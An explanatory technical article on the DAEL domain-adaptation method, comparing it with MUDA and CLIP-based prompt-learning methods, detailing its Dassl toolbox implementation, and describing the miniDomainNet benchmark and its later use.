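This comparison shows that heavy distortion alone doesn't explain DAEL's results. It doesn't show that the ensemble is the key, which is what Zhou and colleagues conclude, because the earlier methods received the distorted images without the pseudo-labelling that makes good use of them. Adding both the distortion and the pseudo-labelling to M3SDA would have tested the experts more fairly. The single-classifier version is the nearest substitute for that test.

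Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that someone has to design the augmentation for each task. Random flips are unsuitable for digits because a mirrored digit may no longer be valid. Colour distortion may be wrong for fine-grained recognition, such as telling similar bird species apart, because colour can decide the class. They suggest that future methods should find a more flexible way to avoid overfitting to wrong pseudo-labels.

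In the paper's plots of the digit features, the source-only model aligns the target's features poorly with the sources', and several digits overlap. With DAEL, the target's features lie closer to the sources' and form clearer clusters by class. DAEL has no alignment penalty, so this alignment is a by-product of learning to classify the target images. The paper's objection to alignment is therefore best read as an objection to forcing it with a separate penalty. The plots are only rough evidence, because they compress many dimensions into two.

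### One model on pooled sources

A later method came close to DAEL without domain-specific heads. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation Based on the Predictive Uncertainty of Models* (Lee and Lee, 2022) introduced MUDA, which trains one network on all the source images pooled together. The network makes several predictions for each target image, with some of its units randomly switched off each time (Monte Carlo dropout). The spread of these predictions measures the model's uncertainty. Training adjusts the backbone to reduce this spread on target images while keeping the error on source images low.

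MUDA averaged 95.74% on Digit-5 and 60.28% on miniDomainNet, 0.7 and 1.5 points below DAEL. It beat DAEL on sketches, with 57.72% against 55.72%. Lee and Lee describe MUDA as learning features that do not vary between domains, a goal criticised in the DAEL paper. MUDA is also a kind of ensemble, since each random selection of units acts as a slightly different classifier. Its scores suggest that agreement on target images matters more than having one head per source domain.

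The digit comparison is not quite even, because MUDA's network has the same number of layers as DAEL's but adds dropout, and its oracle scored 98.20%, against 97.00% for DAEL's. DAEL may therefore have done slightly better relative to what its network could achieve. On miniDomainNet, both methods used a ResNet-18 but with different training settings.

### DomainNet since CLIP

The best scores on DomainNet now come from methods built on CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match images with their captions. CLIP can classify images without training on the task (zero-shot classification) by comparing an image with one phrase per class, such as "a photo of a dog", and picking the closest. Prompt-learning methods usually keep CLIP's weights fixed and replace some of the words in these phrases with trainable numbers.

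*Preserving Clusters in Prompt Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Vuong, Phan and colleagues, 2025) compares multi-source prompt-learning methods using CLIP's version of ResNet-101. These methods scored between 54.1% and 56.2%, and zero-shot CLIP averaged 50.5%. The older multi-source methods without CLIP, apart from M3SDA, scored 47.0% to 48.6%. DAEL is not in the comparison, but its published score of 48.7% would put it at the top of the older group, below zero-shot CLIP.

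Zero-shot CLIP has a higher average than DAEL only because of its scores on infographics (42.0% against DAEL's 26.5%) and photographs (79.3% against 65.0%). DAEL's published scores are higher on the other four of the six domains, by 9.5 points on clipart, 6.5 on sketches, and less on paintings and quickdraw. Quickdraw was also hard for the multi-source prompt-learning methods, which scored between 10.2% and 11.6% on it.

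Many of these methods also use pseudo-labels, typically CLIP's own zero-shot predictions, and inaccurate labels can also harm them. On the clipart domain of Office-Home, Vuong and colleagues trained a prompt for the target on CLIP's pseudo-labels, and it reached only 29.0% accuracy, compared with 50.4% for zero-shot CLIP. When they improved the labels with prompts trained on the source domains, the target prompt reached 62.9%. The improved labels were also soft probabilities rather than single classes, so the gain may not come entirely from more accurate labels.

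A larger CLIP network raises all the scores. In *Multi-Prompt Progressive Alignment for Multi-Source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) reran each method with CLIP's ViT-B/16, a transformer network. Zero-shot CLIP averaged 56.4% and their method 64.1%. Their method first trains a separate model on each source domain. On DomainNet, it then sets the initial pseudo-labels by majority vote among these models, which prevents a single overconfident model from deciding a label, as can happen in DAEL.

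Quickdraw scores in the same comparison ranged from 0.3% to 38.0%. CSR, in which an ensemble of source-specific models and a second network supervise each other, scored highest, and no other method with the same backbone exceeded 20.1%. CSR resembles DAEL more than the prompt-learning methods do. DAEL's failure on doodles is therefore probably not inherent in self-training with source-specific models, although CSR differs from DAEL in other ways.

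These scores do not fairly rank DAEL against CLIP-based methods. CLIP learned from about 400 million captioned images from the web, whereas a ResNet-101 of DAEL's generation was usually pretrained on ImageNet's 1.3 million labelled photographs. The web contains clipart, infographics and sketches whose captions often name the object shown, so CLIP may have had something close to labels for domains that are unlabelled in the DomainNet test. Vuong and colleagues note that they have no access to CLIP's training data and so cannot establish how it relates to the target domain. A fair test would train DAEL's heads on CLIP's backbone, as Chen and colleagues did for CSR.

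## The Dassl toolbox and the miniDomainNet benchmark

Many published comparisons between adaptation methods are hard to interpret because the methods were run with different networks, augmentation and training settings. Zhou and colleagues built Dassl, a toolbox for the deep-learning library PyTorch, to run DAEL and its competitors in one implementation. The name joins the initials of domain adaptation (DA) and semi-supervised learning (SSL). According to the toolbox's README, the developers included semi-supervised methods because both fields study how to use unlabelled data.

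The shared code matters most for the miniDomainNet results. Unlike DomainNet and PACS, the dataset was new and had no published scores to copy, so every baseline had to run in the authors' own set-up.

### How the toolbox works

A Dassl experiment combines configuration files, a data manager and a trainer. One configuration file sets the image size and network for a dataset, and another sets the learning rate and other options for a method. The data manager turns lists of images into batches, and the trainer contains the method. A user can replace the source-only baseline with MCD, for example, by changing only the trainer's name in the command. Both methods then run under the same conditions, although settings that suit the baseline may not suit MCD.

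Dassl has two base trainers. TrainerX handles only labelled images, which is what DG needs, and TrainerXU handles labelled and unlabelled images together. Both contain the training loop, so adding a new method mainly requires writing one function that computes the loss and updates the network. In *domain mix*, a DG trainer that blends pairs of training images and their labels, this function is about a dozen lines long. The complete FixMatch trainer, *fixmatch.py*, has 112 lines and *dael.py* has 210. Both build on TrainerXU.

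By late 2022, the *Dassl* README listed 18 methods: seven for single-source adaptation, two for multi-source adaptation (DAEL and M3SDA), five for DG and four for semi-supervised learning. The list does not include CMSS, the strongest competitor to DAEL on DomainNet, or CORAL, the alignment method that slightly outperformed plain training in DomainBed.

### The DAEL trainer

The linear layer of each expert in *dael.py* maps the 512 features of a ResNet-18 to the 126 classes of miniDomainNet, so it has 64,638 trainable parameters, about 0.6% of the backbone's 11 million. Extra experts therefore add almost no memory.

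The sampler fills each batch with equal numbers of images from the source domains, grouped by domain. The trainer splits the batch into equal consecutive pieces and reads the domain of each piece from its first image. If the images were in any other order, the trainer would send some to the wrong expert without producing an error, so the program checks at the start that the right sampler is in use.

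The code uses the expert's prediction for each piece in the label loss and again, detached, as the target of the consistency loss. PyTorch treats the detached prediction as a constant, so no gradient flows through it.

For target images, the code applies the confidence threshold as a mask that multiplies each image's loss by 1 or 0. The trainer then adds the losses and updates the backbone and heads together. At test time, it runs the backbone only once per image before averaging the heads' predictions.

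This trainer works only for domain adaptation, because it requires a separate set of unlabelled images. It is also the only DAEL trainer that the README's list of methods links to. A domain generalization version has to start from TrainerX and leave out the steps for target images.

### One batch on miniDomainNet

Zhou and colleagues used 64 images per domain. With three sources, a batch therefore has 192 labelled source images and 64 unlabelled target images. The code makes two copies of each and processes them in groups of 64:

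| Images | Copies | Heads that predict | Predictions | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 target | weak | all three | 192 | pseudo-labels |
| 3 × 64 source | weak | the domain's expert | 192 | label loss; target for the consistency loss |
| 3 × 64 source | strong | the two non-experts | 384 | consistency loss |
| 64 target | strong | all three | 192 | target loss |

In each DAEL training step, the backbone processes 512 images in eight passes, and the heads make 960 predictions of 126 probabilities each. A source-only model with the same source batch would process 192 images, so DAEL requires roughly 2.7 times as much backbone computation. The actual ratio is a little lower because the 64 weakly augmented copies of target images need no gradient.

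### What the formulas leave open

Zhou and colleagues give pseudo-code in an appendix, but someone rebuilding DAEL from the formulas could still get several details wrong.

Batch normalisation, a standard component of ResNets, rescales features using the mean and variance of the images processed together. Because *dael.py* sends each domain through the backbone separately, each domain is rescaled by its own statistics during training. Processing all 192 source images in one pass would use the statistics of the mixture instead. The separate passes give every domain's features a similar mean and variance at each normalisation layer. This is a mild form of alignment, although the paper presents DAEL as an alternative to alignment. None of the paper's component tests isolates this effect.

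At test time, batch normalisation uses running averages collected during training. Two of the eight passes in each step contain target images, so these images account for about a quarter of the averages. One of the two passes only produces pseudo-labels, but it still updates the averages because switching off gradients in PyTorch does not prevent this. Unlabelled target images can therefore influence the model even when none of their pseudo-labels passes the threshold.

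Other details are more mundane:

- The heads output probabilities, while PyTorch's built-in cross-entropy function expects raw scores. Using that function here would apply the softmax twice. The DAEL code computes the logarithm itself and first adds 0.00001 to each probability, which caps the loss on one image at about 11.5.
- A setting allows fewer domains per batch than there are sources. The consistency loss then averages only the non-experts whose domains are in the batch, whereas the target loss still averages all the heads.
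- The list of strong distortions is in the configuration file. The trainer refuses to run without one but does not specify what it should contain.

The developers also changed how Dassl prepares test images in October 2021, a month after the paper's final preprint. The toolbox now preserves an image's proportions and crops the centre. According to the *Dassl* README, this makes no difference to square images, but many pictures in DomainNet are not square. The current code may therefore give slightly different scores from the published ones, even with identical training.

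### A smaller DomainNet

Zhou and colleagues created miniDomainNet because training a single model on the full DomainNet takes several GPU days. It has about a quarter of the images and a little over a third of the classes, and its images are reduced to 96 by 96 pixels. Images at 224 by 224, a common input size for such networks, have 5.4 times as many pixels.

| Domain | Images | Average per class |
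|---|---|---|
| Clipart | 18,703 | 148 |
| Painting | 31,202 | 248 |
| Real (photographs) | 65,609 | 521 |
| Sketch | 24,492 | 194 |
| **Total** | 140,006 | 1,111 |

Photographs make up almost half the collection. Because a DAEL batch contains equal numbers of images from each source, each clipart image appears in training about three and a half times as often as each photograph.

miniDomainNet leaves out part of DomainNet to save computing time and to remove domains and classes with many wrong labels. Cleaner labels make accuracy easier to interpret. Kuniaki Saito and colleagues had made a similar selection in 2019, now usually called DomainNet126, with the same four domains and number of classes. miniDomainNet also favours DAEL, because it leaves out the two domains on which CMSS did better.

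While working with the full DomainNet, Zhou and colleagues found that the official split of the Painting domain has test images but no training images for the class "t-shirt". An oracle trained only on paintings has no labelled t-shirts to learn from, so it will almost certainly misclassify all of them. If Painting is a source domain, DAEL's painting expert can learn about t-shirts only from the other experts. The flaw involves only one of 345 classes, so its effect on average accuracy is probably small, but it affects everyone who uses the official split.

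miniDomainNet consists of new lists that point to DomainNet's images, so users still have to download the full dataset. The image size is a setting in Dassl, and later researchers can easily use the same lists with larger images.

### Later use of the benchmark

Researchers still use miniDomainNet, though often for problems other than DAEL's. Li, Gholamzadeh Khoee and Yu (2025), in *Latent Domain Prompt Learning for Vision-Language Models*, kept its original test, in which each domain in turn is the unseen target. Using CLIP with a ViT-B/16 network, they measured 84.10% for zero-shot classification, 85.82% for their own method and 86.23% for the best method in their comparison. All of these are far above the ResNet-18 oracle's 69.26% in the DAEL paper. Only about two points separate zero-shot CLIP from the best method, so the benchmark has little room left to distinguish between CLIP-based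 methods.

In the same paper, Li and colleagues train a separate prompt for each of several groups of images, which they find by clustering instead of using domain labels. On Office-Home, switching to human-assigned domains lowered accuracy from 85.13% to 84.53%, which suggests that labels such as "clipart", which DAEL uses to assign images to its experts, are not always the best way to divide them. Weighting the prompts by their similarity to the test image barely improved on a plain average (85.05%), the method DAEL uses to combine its experts.

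Plain averaging may do more harm on other datasets. Li and colleagues calculated how often at least one prompt gave the right answer. This rate exceeded their method's accuracy by only 3 points on Office-Home, but by 12 points on Terra Incognita, a collection of wildlife photographs from automatic cameras. One prompt could handle night-time images well while others failed badly, and combining them often produced a wrong answer.

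Qi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Diffusion Fine-Tuning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, reverse DAEL's arrangement by adapting from one labelled domain to each of the other three, which gives 12 source-target pairs. Their method, MUSE, fine-tunes the image generator SDXL. One shared component learns the classes from labelled source images, and a small component for each target learns its style. The generator can then turn a photograph of a lion into a clipart, painted or sketched lion with the same label. This gives the downstream classifier labelled images in the target's style, while DAEL has to predict the labels of real target images.

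*Cross-Domain Attribute Alignment with CLIP* (2025) trains its model on six successive groups of 20 classes, which leaves six of the 126 classes over. *OSLoPrompt* (2025), which deals with few labels and with classes absent from training, lists 125 classes for Mini-DomainNet. Scores reported under the same dataset name may therefore be based on different classes as well as different image sizes.

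DomainNet126 also remains in use. *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (2026) introduces a version with 122,505 images to study uneven class sizes. Each class has between 134 and 802 photographs, but some classes have only one painting. The average class sizes in miniDomainNet are less extreme, but they do not show how small its rarest classes are. Small classes are a bigger problem for a method with one head per domain than for one that pools its sources, because the label loss for a painting expert uses only paintings.

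### CoOp and other projects built on Dassl

The best-known project built on Dassl is CoOp, the code for Zhou's work on prompt learning with CLIP. It uses Dassl's general code for loading datasets, configuring experiments and training models, but not DAEL's experts or losses. CoOp has since become more popular than the toolbox. The software tracker Good First Issue's *KaiyangZhou repositories* lists 2,211 stars (users' bookmarks) for CoOp and 1,421 for Dassl. CoOp has also influenced other research. Li and colleagues, for instance, adopted its training settings and used it as a baseline.

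Zhou's group used Dassl for later work on domain generalization (DG), including MixStyle, which mixes the visual styles of training images, and a benchmark for DG with few labels. Outside researchers contributed the DG methods DDG and EFDM and the adaptation method CDAC. Some later projects include a complete copy of the toolbox in their own code, which protects them from changes to the original but means they do not automatically receive corrections.

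### Limits and maintenance

Dassl does not support efficient training on several GPUs because it uses PyTorch's DataParallel, in which one process distributes each batch among the GPUs, instead of the faster DistributedDataParallel, which runs a separate process on each. This hardly matters for a ResNet-18 on 96-pixel images, but it slows the training of larger networks. According to the *Dassl* README, the toolbox has no detailed documentation because its developers want researchers to read the source code. That is reasonable advice for DAEL, since much of its behaviour depends on details of the program.

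Development appears to have stopped. RepositoryStats' *KaiyangZhou / Dassl.pytorch* (2025) dates the repository to 10 March 2020, six days before the first version of the DAEL paper, and counts 306 commits (recorded changes to the code). The last commit was on 6 October 2022, according to Good First Issue, which shows activity in Zhou's other repositories as late as May 2026. In March 2025 Dassl had 24 open issues (public problem reports and questions from users). Its installation instructions still specify Python 3.8, which has received no security fixes since October 2024. But people continue to find the toolbox, and its stars rose from 1,292 in March 2025 to 1,421 in the later count.
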